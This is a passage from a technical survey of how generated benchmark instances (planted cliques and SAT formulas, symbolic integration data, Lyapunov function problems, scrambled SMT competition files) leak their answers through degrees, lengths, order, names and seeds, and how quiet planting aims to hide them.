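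In a graph with 800 vertices, an edge density of 0.65 and a clique of 23 vertices, depth 2 gives clique members an expected degree of 515.5 and other vertices 519.5. Plain planting would give clique members about 8 more edges than other vertices, on average. *Dynamic Local Search for the Maximum Clique Problem* (Pullan and Hoos, 2011) reports average degrees in brock800_1 of 515 for the hidden vertices and 519 for the whole graph, almost exactly the depth-2 figures.

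The hidden vertices have low degrees in only some of the brock graphs. IRIDIA's *DIMACS benchmark set*, a web page by an artificial intelligence laboratory in Brussels, lists median degrees for six of these graphs. The last two columns of the table come from Pullan and Hoos and concern their search program, which is explained below.

| Graph | Hidden clique | Median degree, all vertices | Median degree, hidden vertices | Best penalty delay | Mean search time |
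|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| brock200_2 | 12 | 99 | 101 | 2 | 0.02 s |
| brock200_4 | 17 | 131 | 134 | 2 | 0.05 s |
| brock400_2 | 29 | 299 | 299 | 15 | 0.48 s |
| brock400_4 | 33 | 299 | 299 | 15 | 0.07 s |
| brock800_2 | 24 | 521 | 516.5 | 45 | 15.7 s |
| brock800_4 | 26 | 519 | 512 | 45 | 8.9 s |

Only the two largest graphs fit IRIDIA's description of the family as having cliques hidden among vertices of relatively low degree. Even there, the clique's degrees are lower by only about half a standard deviation or less, so a solver could not find the clique by looking for low degrees. But a solver that prefers high degrees is biased against the clique's vertices. That preference is sensible on ordinary random graphs, because in all nine on IRIDIA's list the median degree of the best known clique's vertices is 1 to 9 edges higher than that of the whole graph.

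The program also leaves a regularity unrelated to average degrees. It spreads the missing edges so evenly that, with 800 vertices and a clique of 23, every vertex outside the clique has edges to either 14 or 15 members. If it drew these edges independently, about ten outside vertices would have edges to 20 or more members. Such vertices can help a local search, which often swaps one vertex of its current clique for another, so their absence may partly explain why these graphs are hard.

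Pullan and Hoos's program chooses among the available vertices by taking one with the fewest penalty points, not by comparing degrees. It builds a clique by adding vertices, swaps some when it can add no more, and then gives one penalty point to every vertex in the clique it has reached. Well-connected vertices fit into more cliques, so they tend to collect more points, and the program gradually turns to others. Every vertex with points loses one each time a set number of updates, called the penalty delay, has passed. A delay of 1 cancels each point at once, which switches the penalties off.

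Pullan and Hoos tried several delays for each graph and reported the best result. With the best delay, the program found the hidden clique in all 100 runs on every brock graph. The best delay was 45 for the brock graphs with 800 vertices, but 1 for the ordinary random graphs of the C family, even those with 1,000 to 4,000 vertices. This tuning cannot produce a false answer, because the program still has to find a real clique. But it fits the search to the way the generator hides its cliques, so the running times on brock graphs are a poor guide to how the same setting would do on ordinary random graphs.

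## How do size, length, order and names reveal an answer?

A generator also determines the length of a problem and its answer, and the order and names of the problem's parts in a file. These features can depend on the answer even if the constraints are unbiased. For example, the number of rules in a logic puzzle can help predict its label. Researchers have studied length most closely in symbolic integration, the task of finding a formula whose derivative is a given formula.

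### Integrals made forwards and backwards

Differentiation follows fixed rules that always work, while integration often requires a search. In *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, Lample and Charton (2019) trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, to write down integrals. They needed tens of millions of problems with answers and made them in three ways.

*Forward generation* draws a random function with up to 15 operators and tries to integrate it with SymPy, a computer algebra program. If SymPy fails, the generator discards the function. *Backward generation* draws a random function as the answer and differentiates it to get the problem. This is a form of planting, because the answer comes first.

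The third method, integration by parts, derives new integrals from known ones. For example, if the data already contain the integral of sin x, which is −cos x, the generator can use it to compute the integral of x cos x, which is x sin x + cos x.

The three methods produce problems and answers of very different lengths. The table gives the average lengths in symbols, counting each operator, function or variable as one.

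| Generator | Problem length | Answer length |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 18.9 | 49.6 |
| Backward | 70.2 | 21.3 |
| By parts | 17.5 | 26.4 |

Backward problems are long because differentiation copies parts of the original function. *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration* (Davis, 2019) gives the example of sin(sin(sin(sin(x)))), which has five symbols. Its derivative has 17 because it is a product of four cosines, most of which contain sines.

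A derivative is much shorter than the original function only if most of its terms cancel. For instance, the integral of x³ sin x is −x³ cos x + 3x² sin x + 6x cos x − 6 sin x. Differentiating this produces seven terms, six of which cancel because their coefficients match. A backward generator is very unlikely to draw a function with such coefficients, so backward data contain few of the short problems with long answers that are typical of forward data.

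Lample and Charton tested each network on 5,000 new problems from each generator. The table shows the percentage of problems each network solved when it could make 50 guesses per problem. A program checked each guess, for example by differentiating it.

| Training data | Forward test | Backward test | By-parts test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2 | 17.2 | 88.9 |
| Backward | 27.5 | 99.7 | 59.2 |
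| Backward and by parts | 56.1 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| All three | 94.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

The network trained on backward data solved almost every new backward problem but only about a quarter of the forward ones. It cannot have memorised the backward problems, because it was trained on only 40 million of about 10³⁴ possible expressions. Lample and Charton attribute the gap to length. The network learns from backward data that integration shortens expressions, which is usually false for forward problems.

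An answer is much easier to find if the solver can predict its length. With the 19 operators and 11 numbers and variables that Lample and Charton use, each additional operator multiplies the number of possible expressions by almost 200. A solver that correctly predicts seven operators instead of 15 can ignore all but a tiny fraction of the candidates. This is a weak form of solution leakage, because the length narrows the search but doesn't give the answer.

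But length may not explain the whole gap. Forward data contain only functions that SymPy can integrate, and SymPy solves only 30% of the backward test. So the forward-trained network may have scored 17.2% partly because its training data lacked some kinds of integrals. None of these comparisons keeps length fixed while changing the generator, so they can't separate the effect of length from the effect of missing kinds of integrals.

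### Davis's critique and the data that followed

Lample and Charton also compared their network with commercial algebra programs on 500 backward problems. With a single guess per problem, the network solved 98.4%, while Mathematica solved 84.0% within 30 seconds per problem. They left out forward problems because a computer algebra program had already solved all of them when they were generated.

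Davis objects that this test covers a special class of problems, very long functions with a much shorter integral. He considers the network's performance on that class impressive, but thinks the claim that it outperforms Mathematica at integration is "very much overstated". The results for SymPy support him, because whether SymPy or the network scores higher depends on which generator made the test. SymPy solves 30% of the backward test and, by construction, all of the forward test. The network trained on backward and by-parts data solves 99.7% of the backward test and 56.1% of the forward test.

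Davis adds that every test problem has an answer made of elementary functions, such as powers, exponentials and sines. Most complicated functions have no such integral, and a small change to a backward problem will almost always produce a function without one. The network would still output an answer, while Mathematica would presumably stop without an answer or run out of time. Differentiating the network's answer can show that it is wrong, but this check needs a good program for simplifying expressions.

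Davis also suspects that the order of factors can leak the answer. The derivative of a nested function such as e^(sin(x²)) is a product with one factor per level: 2x · cos(x²) · e^(sin(x²)). If the differentiation program always writes the outermost level last, a solver can learn where to find the answer, which in this example is the last factor. The three factors can be written in six orders, and a network that has seen only one of them may fail on the other five. Davis presents this as an untested possibility. Lample and Charton simplify their expressions before storing them, which could change the order, but the simplifier may also put factors in a fixed order.

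Charton replied to a different point, Davis's question about problems that become easy once simplified, such as the integral of sin²(e^(e^x)) + cos²(e^(e^x)), whose integrand equals 1. Charton told him that the system did not simplify at that stage and would not have been able to solve them. To address length, Lample and Charton mix the generators. This worked in their tests, where the network trained on all three kinds of data solved at least 94% of each test.

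Barket and colleagues are less sure that training on all three kinds of data removes the overfitting. In *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023), they point out that it may instead just teach the network three sets of patterns. Testing on problems from the same three generators cannot show which has happened. Barket and colleagues later built generators based on classical integration algorithms, partly to supply the missing pairs in which problem and answer have similar lengths, according to *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (Shafiq, England and Zaidi, 2026).

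Shafiq and colleagues also describe an analysis in which up to 74% of Lample and Charton's test expressions differed from a training expression only in a constant or a sign. A network may therefore score well on new problems from the same generator partly because some are near-copies of training problems. For an independent test, Shafiq and colleagues point to more than 72,000 integration problems written for Rubi, a rule-based integration system. These problems can have regularities of their own, but a network can't have learned them from its training generator.

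The length problem also occurs with Gröbner bases, sets of polynomials that make a system of polynomial equations easier to solve. Kera and colleagues trained transformers to compute these bases. To generate data, they drew a random Gröbner basis and worked back to a more complicated system with the same solutions. Shafiq and colleagues judge the resulting data "quite biased" in the relative lengths of the system and the basis.

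### Keeping a model from undoing the generator

Backward generation is most useful where nobody has a general method for finding answers, because forward generation then covers only special cases. *Global Lyapunov functions* (Alfarano, Charton and Hayat, 2024) uses it for a problem that has been open for more than a century. The problem is to find a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that shows a system is stable, from the equations that describe how the system moves. This function behaves somewhat like energy. It is zero at the resting point and positive elsewhere, grows without limit far from that point, and never increases as the system moves.

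Alfarano and colleagues illustrate the main danger with a simpler task, finding the roots of a polynomial. A generator can pick the roots 3, 5 and 7 and build the polynomial 2(X² + 1)(X − 3)(X − 5)(X − 7). A solver can read those roots directly from this form, but has to do some work to find them if the polynomial is multiplied out to 2X⁵ − 30X⁴ + 144X³ − 240X² + 142X − 210.

For stable systems, the generator first draws a random Lyapunov function V and then builds a system around it. The simplest such system always moves straight downhill on V, but its equations are just the derivatives of V with a minus sign, so a solver can recover V by integrating them. To prevent this, the generator multiplies each component of the downhill movement by a random function that is never negative, and adds random sideways movement, along which V stays constant.

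Take V = x² + y². Moving straight downhill means that x changes at the rate −2x and y at the rate −2y. Suppose the generator multiplies these rates by 1 and 4 and adds 3x times the sideways direction (−y, x). The system becomes

x′ = −2x − 3xy, y′ = −8y + 3x²,

where x′ and y′ are the rates of change. The terms from the sideways movement cancel when one calculates the change in V, which is −4x² − 16y². So V never increases, but the equations no longer show it directly.

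The sideways directions can also reveal the answer. A standard method would scale them to length 1, which in this example means dividing by √(x² + y²), and the expression under the root is V. For other functions, the divisor is the length of the gradient (the list of V's derivatives), and dividing by it still makes V easier to recover. Alfarano and colleagues therefore leave the directions unscaled. They also choose directions simple enough that traces of V's derivatives disappear when a program simplifies the equations.

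Alfarano and colleagues tested whether the network had only learned to reverse the generator's steps by giving it forward problems. They drew random polynomial systems and kept those for which an existing algorithm found a Lyapunov function. The backward-trained network solved 73% of these, compared with 100% of new backward problems, again with 50 guesses per problem. They argue that a network that only reversed the generator would score close to zero. The 73% result rules out pure reversal, but some of the 100% may still come from regularities of the generator.

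The network did worse on forward problems that asked for a *barrier function*, a related quantity that may also be zero away from the resting point. The next table shows the results after Alfarano and colleagues added a few barrier problems to the million backward ones in the training data.

| Barrier problems added | Solved, forward Lyapunov test | Solved, forward barrier test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 35% |
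| 30 | 75% | 61% |
| 300 | 83% | 89% |
| 3,000 | 85% | 93% |
| 30,000 | 89% | 95% |

The 300 added problems made up only 0.03% of the training data, probably too few to teach the network much new mathematics. The network could probably already find many of these functions but was biased toward the kinds of answers its generator usually produces. The gain on the barrier test may partly come from learning patterns typical of the new generator. The gain on Lyapunov problems is better evidence of a general improvement, although similar algorithms produced both sets.

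Results on systems drawn at random, rather than built around an answer, were very different from those on the backward test. Alfarano and colleagues removed the random systems that a simple test showed to be unstable, then compared the mixed-data network (with 300 barrier problems) with one trained only on forward barrier problems.

| Test | Mixed training data | Forward barrier problems only |
|---|---|---|
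| New backward problems | 99% | 15% |
| Random systems, 2 or 3 equations | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| Random systems, 2 to 5 equations | 10.1% | 8.0% |

The low percentages on random systems are hard to interpret because nobody knows how many of these systems have a Lyapunov function. Both networks found several times as many Lyapunov functions as the best existing program in the comparison, which scored 4.3% and 2.1%. But an 84-point lead on backward problems shrank to at most about two points on random systems, so the backward score is a poor guide to how useful the network is on systems from other sources.

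### Order, names and seeds

A generator can easily leak the answer by accident through the order of items in a file. Suppose a SAT generator starts each clause with a literal that the planted assignment makes true and adds the other two at random. If it doesn't shuffle the literals, a solver can make the first literal of every clause true. At 4.27 clauses per variable, almost 99% of variables come first in at least one clause, so this recovers nearly the whole planted assignment, far more than a majority vote recovers from a naively planted formula.

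Shuffling only some parts of an instance may not be enough. Even if the generator in the clique example shuffles the vertices, it may write the coin-toss edges first and then append the edges it added to complete the clique. The last 95 or so lines of the file then list the clique's members. A safe procedure is to renumber the vertices at random and then sort the edges, so that the order of the file depends only on the renumbered graph. Differences in degree remain because they belong to the graph itself.

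Names can also give away an answer that refers to them. Shafiq and colleagues give an example from cylindrical algebraic decomposition, a method for analysing systems of polynomial equations and inequalities. The method handles the variables one at a time, and their order strongly affects the running time, so researchers train models to predict the fastest order. Three variables have six possible orders, but in the most widely used collection of problems, one order was the fastest far more often than the others.

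Two groups reported this in 2023 and balanced the collection by permuting the variable names, which changes the right answer in a known way and needs no new computation. Models trained on the original collection did poorly on the balanced one, so they had at least partly learned to favour the common order. Models trained on the balanced and enlarged collection did well on it.

A generator's random choices can also reveal the answer if a solver can repeat them. Computers usually derive these choices from a starting number, the *seed*, and the same program with the same seed always produces the same instance. If a benchmark designer publishes the generator and uses seeds 1 to 1,000, a solver can run it with each seed until the instance matches, then take the answer from the program. Gal and colleagues measured 39 milliseconds per run for a pair of formulas with 1,000 variables, and at that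 speed trying all 1,000 seeds takes 39 seconds. Even four billion seeds would take about two days on 1,000 processors. A designer therefore needs secret seeds drawn from a much larger range.

### Scrambled files in solver competitions

The annual competition for SMT solvers has faced several of these problems. SMT, or satisfiability modulo theories, extends SAT with statements about numbers and other objects, such as x > 0. The competition takes its problems from a public library, where many files include a line stating whether the problem is satisfiable. A solver could be written to cheat by reading this line or, if the organisers removed it, by looking up the file in a copy of the library. Looking up the file is contamination rather than leakage from a generator, but rewriting the files defends against both.

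The organisers do this with a program called a scrambler. *Scrambling and Descrambling SMT-LIB Benchmarks* (Weber, 2016) describes the version in use since 2011. It removes comments and the status line, and replaces all names with x1, x2 and so on. It also shuffles declarations, statements and the terms of sums, and randomly turns expressions such as a < b into b > a. These changes don't affect whether the problem is satisfiable.

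Small errors can undermine a scrambling program. In *smt-comp scrambler* (2011), de Moura forwarded a bug report from Christoph Wintersteiger, who had found two original variable names in a scrambled file.

Weber found a more serious weakness in the scrambler, which numbered the names in the order they appeared in the original file before it shuffled anything. Anyone with the original could predict the new names. Weber applied the same numbering to every file in the library and then sorted everything that the scrambler shuffles. Sorting a scrambled file the same way produced exactly the same text as its processed original, so a solver could find the match and report its known answer.

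Weber tested his look-up program on all 154,238 problems from the main track of the 2015 competition. It answered every one correctly in a total of 7,729 seconds. The fastest real solver for each problem took a combined 1,721,874 seconds, about 223 times as long, and 482 problems remained unsolved within the time limit. Weber saw no reason to believe that anyone had cheated this way, since winners gain little beyond recognition and most of the solvers are open source.

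To fix this, Weber proposes assigning the new names at random. Recognising a scrambled file then becomes as hard in general as *graph isomorphism*, the problem of deciding whether two graphs are the same apart from the names of their vertices. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem. But this difficulty concerns the hardest cases, and Weber warns that many or even all of the library's files may still be easy to recognise in practice. The organisers also compute the scrambler's seed only after the deadline for submitting solvers, under rules that make it hard to predict.

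Sorting files also has legitimate uses. Weber's method showed that 30,799 of the library's 196,375 problems with a single question duplicated others, except for names and order. Splitting the library at random into training and test problems will therefore put copies of some training problems in the test. The method also revealed the answers to 119 problems whose status the library listed as unknown, because they matched problems with known answers.

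Scrambling can also make comparisons more reliable among solvers that don't use leaked information. Early SAT competitions scrambled their formulas, and *The Effect of Scrambling CNFs* (Biere and Heule, 2019) revisits the practice for this purpose. Solvers often react strongly to small changes in their input. *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (Amrollahi, Preiner and colleagues, 2024) tries to reduce this sensitivity by converting equivalent inputs to a common form. It shows that a perfect method exists but takes too much computation, so it uses an approximate one. Because of this sensitivity, a solver may slow down on a reordered file even if it wasn't using leaked information. A large drop in a network's accuracy across many reordered files is stronger evidence that the network relied on the order.

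## Can an answer be planted without a detectable trace?

A generator that plants an assignment always leaves a trace of it in the clauses, because it never produces a clause that the assignment violates. Designers can only change which groups of literals show the trace. They have moved it from single literals to pairs and then to larger groups, where a solver needs more clauses or a different method to find it.

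For three-literal clauses, the constraint on the designer fits in one equation. Give each literal a sign of +1 if it agrees with the planted assignment and −1 if it doesn't. If a clause has the signs s₁, s₂ and s₃, then (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃)/8 equals 1 when all three literals disagree and 0 otherwise. All three never disagree, so the average of this expression over the generator's clauses must be 0. Let a be the average of a single sign, b the average product of two signs and c the average product of all three. If the generator treats the three places in a clause alike, multiplying out gives

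3a − 3b + c = 1.

In a random formula without a planted assignment, all three averages are 0. In a planted formula, one or two of them can be 0, but never all three.

### Hiding an assignment and its opposite

Achlioptas and colleagues plant two assignments, a random one and its complement, which gives every variable the opposite value. Their generator draws clauses uniformly from those that both assignments satisfy. This excludes two of the eight sign patterns, the one where no literals agree with the random assignment and the one where all three do. The remaining six patterns contain nine agreeing and nine disagreeing literals, so a majority vote gives no information. These formulas are called *2-hidden*.

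Achlioptas and colleagues compared 2-hidden formulas with naively planted and ordinary random formulas on four solvers. The exact solver zChaff needed almost as many branchings on 2-hidden formulas as on random ones, and 100 to 100,000 times fewer on naively planted ones. These formulas had 1,000 or 3,000 variables. They had 20 to 60 clauses per variable because zChaff could not solve formulas of that size near the critical density, where they are harder.

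All three kinds were about equally hard for Satz, another exact solver. It always tries the value "false" first, regardless of the literal counts, so it doesn't use the bias that makes naive formulas easy for zChaff. A designer who tested naive planting only with Satz would have missed the leak.

The local search program WalkSAT took the same time on 2-hidden and random formulas with 10,000 variables, up to the density where it could no longer solve either. It solved the 2-hidden formulas much faster when it started from an assignment that agreed with one of the two planted assignments on 75% of the variables. So both planted assignments still attract the search, and their effects cancel only halfway between them.

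That balance is unstable. For three-literal clauses, the expected number of solutions is largest at 50% agreement only up to a density of 3.5. At higher densities, it rises as agreement moves away from 50% in either direction, so a search that drifts towards one planted assignment gets more and more help. Jia and colleagues report that WalkSAT solves 2-hidden formulas in polynomial time. They explain that once a few variables agree with one of the planted assignments, neighbouring variables become correlated with that assignment too.

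### Weighting clauses by their true literals

Jia and colleagues go back to a single planted assignment and make some of the seven allowed patterns more likely than others. They give a clause with t agreeing literals a probability proportional to q^t, where the designer chooses q. Naive planting is the case q = 1. A smaller q makes clauses with many agreeing literals rarer, which offsets the exclusion of clauses with no agreeing literals. The resulting formulas are called *q-hidden*.

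The value of q that balances single literals follows from adding up weights. Consider one literal in a clause of k literals. The patterns in which it agrees have a total weight of q(1 + q)^(k−1). The patterns in which it disagrees have a total weight of (1 + q)^(k−1) − 1, where the −1 accounts for the excluded pattern. The two totals are equal if

(1 − q)(1 + q)^(k−1) = 1.

For k = 3, this reduces to q² + q = 1, so q is about 0.618. At that value, about 57% of clauses have one agreeing literal, 35% have two and 7% have three. In a naively planted formula, the shares are 43%, 43% and 14%.

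Jia and colleagues tested these balanced formulas on three solvers. Survey propagation is an incomplete solver from statistical physics that repeatedly updates estimates of which values the clauses force on each variable. On formulas with 10,000 variables, it succeeded up to these densities:

| Formulas | Highest density solved |
|---|---|
| Random | 4.25 |
| Balanced q-hidden | 4.25 |
| 2-hidden | about 4.8 |
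| Naively planted | 5.6 |

Above 4.27 clauses per variable, random formulas almost never have a solution, while balanced ones always have at least one. Survey propagation failed on both at the same point, so the planted solution gave it no advantage. It also fails on naive formulas above 5.6, where additional clauses should make the planted assignment easier to find. Achlioptas and colleagues call that result surprising, and neither group explains it.

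Jia and colleagues ran the solver zChaff on formulas of 200 variables at densities from 4 to 8 and took the median of 49 runs. Balanced formulas were about as hard as random ones, and both were hardest near the critical density. Naive formulas were far easier.

WalkSAT separated balanced from 2-hidden formulas more clearly. At density 5.5, its running time grew polynomially with the number of variables on naive and 2-hidden formulas but exponentially on balanced ones. The largest of these formulas had 600 variables, so the curves only suggest exponential growth.

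### The signal that remains in pairs

For each generator, the table shows the three averages from the start of this section. In the parity generator, every clause has an odd number of agreeing literals, either one or three. The row for q = 0.3 is for a variant explained below.

| Generator | One literal (a) | Two literals (b) | Three literals (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, nothing planted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
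| Naive | 1/7 | −1/7 | 1/7 |
| 2-hidden | 0 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Balanced q-hidden (q = 0.618) | 0 | −0.236 | 0.292 |
| q-hidden with q = 0.3 | −0.153 | −0.303 | 0.549 |
| Parity | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both repairs remove the bias in single literals but leave a larger bias in pairs of literals than naive planting does. In a 2-hidden formula, for example, two literals in the same clause both agree or both disagree with the hidden assignment only a third of the time, compared with half the time in a random formula. The spectral methods described earlier for planted formulas use this kind of bias.

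Local search is much less sensitive to it. Take an assignment that agrees with the planted one on a share α of the variables, and let m = 2α − 1, so that m is 0 at 50% agreement and 1 at the planted assignment. This assignment violates a random clause with probability

(1 − 3am + 3bm² − cm³)/8.

A random starting assignment for 1,000 variables typically has an m of about ±0.03. The effect of a bias in pairs scales with m², so at the start it is about 30 times weaker than the effect of an equally large bias in single literals. A spectral method avoids this problem because it combines the evidence from all pairs without needing a starting assignment.

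A balanced q-hidden formula has the same clause statistics as a mixture of about 71% 2-hidden clauses and 29% parity clauses. Any other three-literal generator with balanced single literals also matches a mixture of these two types, in some proportion, if it treats the three positions in a clause alike. Removing the bias in pairs as well requires using only parity clauses, because every clause must then have an odd number of true literals under the planted answer.

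### Formulas that point the wrong way

Jia and colleagues also tried values of q below 0.618, where literals disagree with the planted assignment more often than they agree. They call the resulting formulas *deceptive*, because a solver that follows the majority of literals moves away from the planted assignment.

At low densities, deceptive formulas are easy to solve because they have other solutions that agree with the planted assignment on well under half the variables, and solvers that follow the literals find them. These solutions disappear as the density rises. For q = 0.5, their expected number falls below one at a density of about 5.6, where the last ones agree with the planted assignment on roughly 27% of the variables.

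Beyond that point, only solutions near the planted assignment remain, and the literals still point away from them. In the experiments, zChaff's running time peaked, survey propagation stopped working and WalkSAT's running time jumped, all at about the same density for a given q. With q = 0.4 and only 200 variables, WalkSAT could not practically solve formulas above a density of about 5, even with 100 million steps.

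This hardness depends on which way the solver assumes the literals are biased. At q = 0.3, a literal disagrees with the planted assignment 57.6% of the time, while in a naive formula it agrees 57.1% of the time. The two biases are almost equally strong but opposite in direction. A solver that inverts the majority vote, choosing the value that makes fewer of a variable's literals true, would get about 73% of the variables right at density 5.5, compared with about 72% for the ordinary vote on a naive formula of the same density.

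Jia and colleagues do not discuss such a solver, and the three they tested were not designed for deceptive formulas. A network trained on deceptive formulas with their solutions could learn the inversion from examples. This would give it a good hint but not yet a solution, because the inverted vote makes most literals false and so violates many clauses. A greedy search that tried to repair those clauses might flip correct values back. Still, deceptive planting only reverses the direction of the leak in single literals. The reversal helps against solvers with a fixed rule, but much less against solvers that learn the rule from the generator's output.

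### When planted and random instances are equivalent

A stronger aim is to make planted instances equivalent to random ones, so that no test can reliably tell them apart. In *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Krzakala and Zdeborová (2009) call this *quiet planting* and demonstrate it for graph colouring, using a generator that picks each vertex's colour at random.

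Planting favours instances with many solutions, but this bias doesn't matter if nearly all random instances have about the same number of solutions. In sparse random graphs, the number of colourings varies little enough below a density called the *condensation threshold*, above which a few large groups of similar colourings contain most of the solutions. If almost all random graphs below the threshold have a property, almost all planted graphs have it too.

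Krzakala and Zdeborová checked this with graphs of 100,000 vertices and five colours. A local search program made the same progress on planted and random graphs at average degrees from 11.5 to 13.5. At somewhat higher degrees, random graphs can no longer be coloured, while planted ones still can. None of the algorithms they tried could find the planted colouring in polynomial time until the average degree exceeded 16, after which it was easy to find.

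The threshold of 16 comes from subtracting one from the number of colours, five, and squaring the result. At this threshold, *belief propagation*, an algorithm that repeatedly updates its estimate of each vertex's colour using the estimates for neighbouring vertices, starts to amplify small hints about the planted colouring. With three colours, the threshold is 4 and planted graphs are easy to colour at every degree, so the difficulty depends on the number of colours as well as the planting method.

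Krzakala and Zdeborová noted that their approach did not cover satisfiability, where naive planting leaves single literals biased. Krzakala, Mézard and Zdeborová (2012), in *Reweighted belief propagation and quiet planting for random K-SAT*, extended it by weighting each clause according to how many of its literals agree with the planted assignment. This works exactly when the weights balance single literals, as they do in the balanced q-hidden formulas of Jia and colleagues, who had apparently not noticed the equivalence. The table gives the relevant densities for q-hidden formulas with the balanced value of q.

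| Literals per clause | Random formulas lose their solutions above | Planted and random formulas equivalent up to | Belief propagation finds the planted signal above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.27 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| 4 | 9.93 | 8.40 | 10.91 |
| 5 | 21.12 | 19.30 | 35.40 |
| 6 | 43.4 | 41.3 | 111.1 |

With three literals per clause, the guarantee holds only up to a density of 2.99, where random formulas are still easy. Achlioptas and colleagues mention a simple heuristic that often solves random formulas up to 3.52 without backtracking. At 4.25, where survey propagation failed, balanced formulas are no longer equivalent to random ones. The theory predicts that belief propagation adapted to the generator's weights would find an assignment that agrees with the planted one more often than chance. So survey propagation's failure is not evidence that balanced formulas carry no trace at that density.

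The value 2.99 comes from the bias in pairs. At density r, a variable shares clauses with about 6r other variables, and each connection passes on a hint of strength b. Hints grow from one round of updates to the next if 6rb² > 1. This happens at densities above 2.99 when b = −0.236, and above 1.5 when b = −1/3, as in 2-hidden formulas. The threshold for colouring with k colours has the same form, with the average degree in place of 6r and 1/(k − 1) as the strength of each hint.

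Longer clauses give the designer a much wider range of densities to work with. With four literals per clause, planted formulas are equivalent to random ones up to a density of 8.40. Between 8.40 and 10.91, the two kinds differ, but belief propagation started without a hint doesn't detect the difference. Random formulas stop having solutions at 9.93, which falls within this range, so the designer can plant solutions on both sides of that threshold.

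Some other problems allow quiet planting wherever random instances have solutions. Zdeborová and Krzakala (2009), in *Quiet Planting in the Locked Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, study constraints such as "exactly one of these three variables is true", where changing any single variable violates a satisfied constraint. For a large class of these locked problems, planted and random instances are equivalent up to the density where random ones lose their solutions. Just beyond that density, a planted instance usually has exactly one solution (or two, if the problem is symmetric), and no known efficient algorithm finds it. Researchers use single-solution instances to test quantum algorithms, and earlier generators needed exponential time to produce them. But locked problems may be easier than ordinary SAT for exact solvers, because each decision forces the values of more variables.

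Most of these thresholds come from the *cavity method*, a technique from statistical physics that has not been fully proved correct. Krzakala and colleagues call their results "presumably-exact conjectures". For balanced three-literal formulas, a rigorous calculation supports the underlying argument up to a density of 2.57. All the thresholds describe the limit of very large instances, so a test could still separate planted from random instances of a few hundred variables.

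A planted instance that is equivalent to random instances is only as hard as a random instance of the same density, which may be easy.

### How many clauses a statistical solver needs

Even at densities where planted and random formulas differ, it may be that no efficient solver can find the difference. *On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions* proves such a result for a large class of solvers. The result depends on the generator's distribution complexity r, the size of the smallest group of literals whose signs show a bias. In the table of averages, r is the position of the first nonzero column: 1 for naive planting, 2 for 2-hidden and balanced q-hidden formulas, and 3 for parity.

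The class consists of *statistical algorithms*, which use only averages over the generator's clauses and never examine individual clauses. For example, an algorithm might query the share of clauses in which variables 5 and 9 both appear with the same sign. The answer has the error expected from estimating that share on a limited number of random clauses. Many common methods work this way or have versions that do, including spectral methods, most convex optimization and simulated annealing.

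The proof is about telling a planted formula from a random one, which is no harder than finding the planted assignment. If each query returns a single share, an efficient statistical algorithm needs about n^r clauses, where n is the number of variables. If a query can sort clauses into many categories at once, the algorithm needs about n^(r/2), which is also roughly what the best known algorithms need. These figures leave out constants and logarithms.

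For 1,000 variables, n^(r/2) is 1,000 clauses at r = 2, about 32,000 at r = 3 and a million at r = 4. At r = 2, the barrier is a fixed number of clauses per variable, in line with the thresholds of 1.5 and 2.99 above. When r is 3 or more, the barrier in clauses per variable grows with n, so a designer can hide the assignment at any fixed density by making the formula large enough.

The bound holds even if the solver knows the generator's sign probabilities. Training on millions of formulas from the same generator would therefore not help a learned solver beat the bound, as long as what it computes on a new formula amounts to a statistical algorithm. The bound does not cover exact solvers such as zChaff, because they work with individual clauses. The evidence that planted formulas are hard for these solvers is mainly experimental.

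With four literals per clause, a designer can reach r = 3 without using parity clauses. One way is to give the sign patterns these probabilities:

| Agreeing literals | Number of patterns | Probability of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4/32 | 4/32 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/32 | 4/32 |
| 2 | 6 | 2/32 | 12/32 |
| 1 | 4 | 3/32 | 12/32 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Single literals and pairs show no bias here, but the product of three signs averages 1/4. In general, this method can give clauses of k literals a complexity of k − 1. The maximum complexity, k, requires parity.

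### Planting several solutions

Ahmadi and colleagues extend quiet planting to many solutions, which can differ in any way the designer wants. They argue that solvers may exploit planted solutions that are too similar, which would make a test less informative.

Earlier generators choose a clause's variables first and then its sign pattern, with the same pattern probabilities for every choice of variables. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that such a generator cannot plant a second solution that differs from the first in exactly k variables, where k is the clause length, because some choice of variables would always produce a clause that the second solution violates. The two solutions in a 2-hidden formula avoid this problem because they differ in every variable. Ahmadi and colleagues' generator therefore lets the pattern probabilities depend on which variables are in the clause.

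Suppose the designer wants to plant three assignments in a formula with six literals per clause. For each clause, the generator picks six variables and uses two overlapping groups of positions, 1 to 4 and 3 to 6. At least two of the three assignments must agree on whether the number of true variables in the first group is odd or even. The generator can therefore choose signs that give both of these assignments an odd number of true literals in the group, which means at least one, so both satisfy the clause. It then chooses signs that give the third assignment an odd number of true literals in the second group, and otherwise leaves the signs random.

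The two groups must each have more than one place that the other lacks. Otherwise, the signs in the two unshared places would depend on each other, creating a bias in pairs. In the example, combining the two conditions gives a third condition on places 1, 2, 5 and 6, which also involves four literals. Any three literals in a clause therefore look completely random, and the distribution complexity is 4.

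Choosing groups with this property is the same problem as designing a *linear code*, a set of bit strings that differ from one another in many places, which engineers use to correct transmission errors. A code with strings of length k, 2^t members and at least r differences between any two of them allows up to 2^t − 1 planted assignments at complexity r. The Hamming code of length 7 has 16 members that differ in at least three places, so it allows up to 15 planted assignments in seven-literal clauses, with a barrier of about n^1.5 clauses. With a single planted assignment, seven-literal parity clauses would raise the barrier to about n^3.5, so planting more assignments makes the planting easier to detect.

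The designer also has to keep the planted set secret, because a solver given the assignments could just check them. The generator therefore picks a random set of variables and flips their values in all the planted assignments. This changes every assignment but preserves the differences between them.

### Gaussian elimination and the noise remedy

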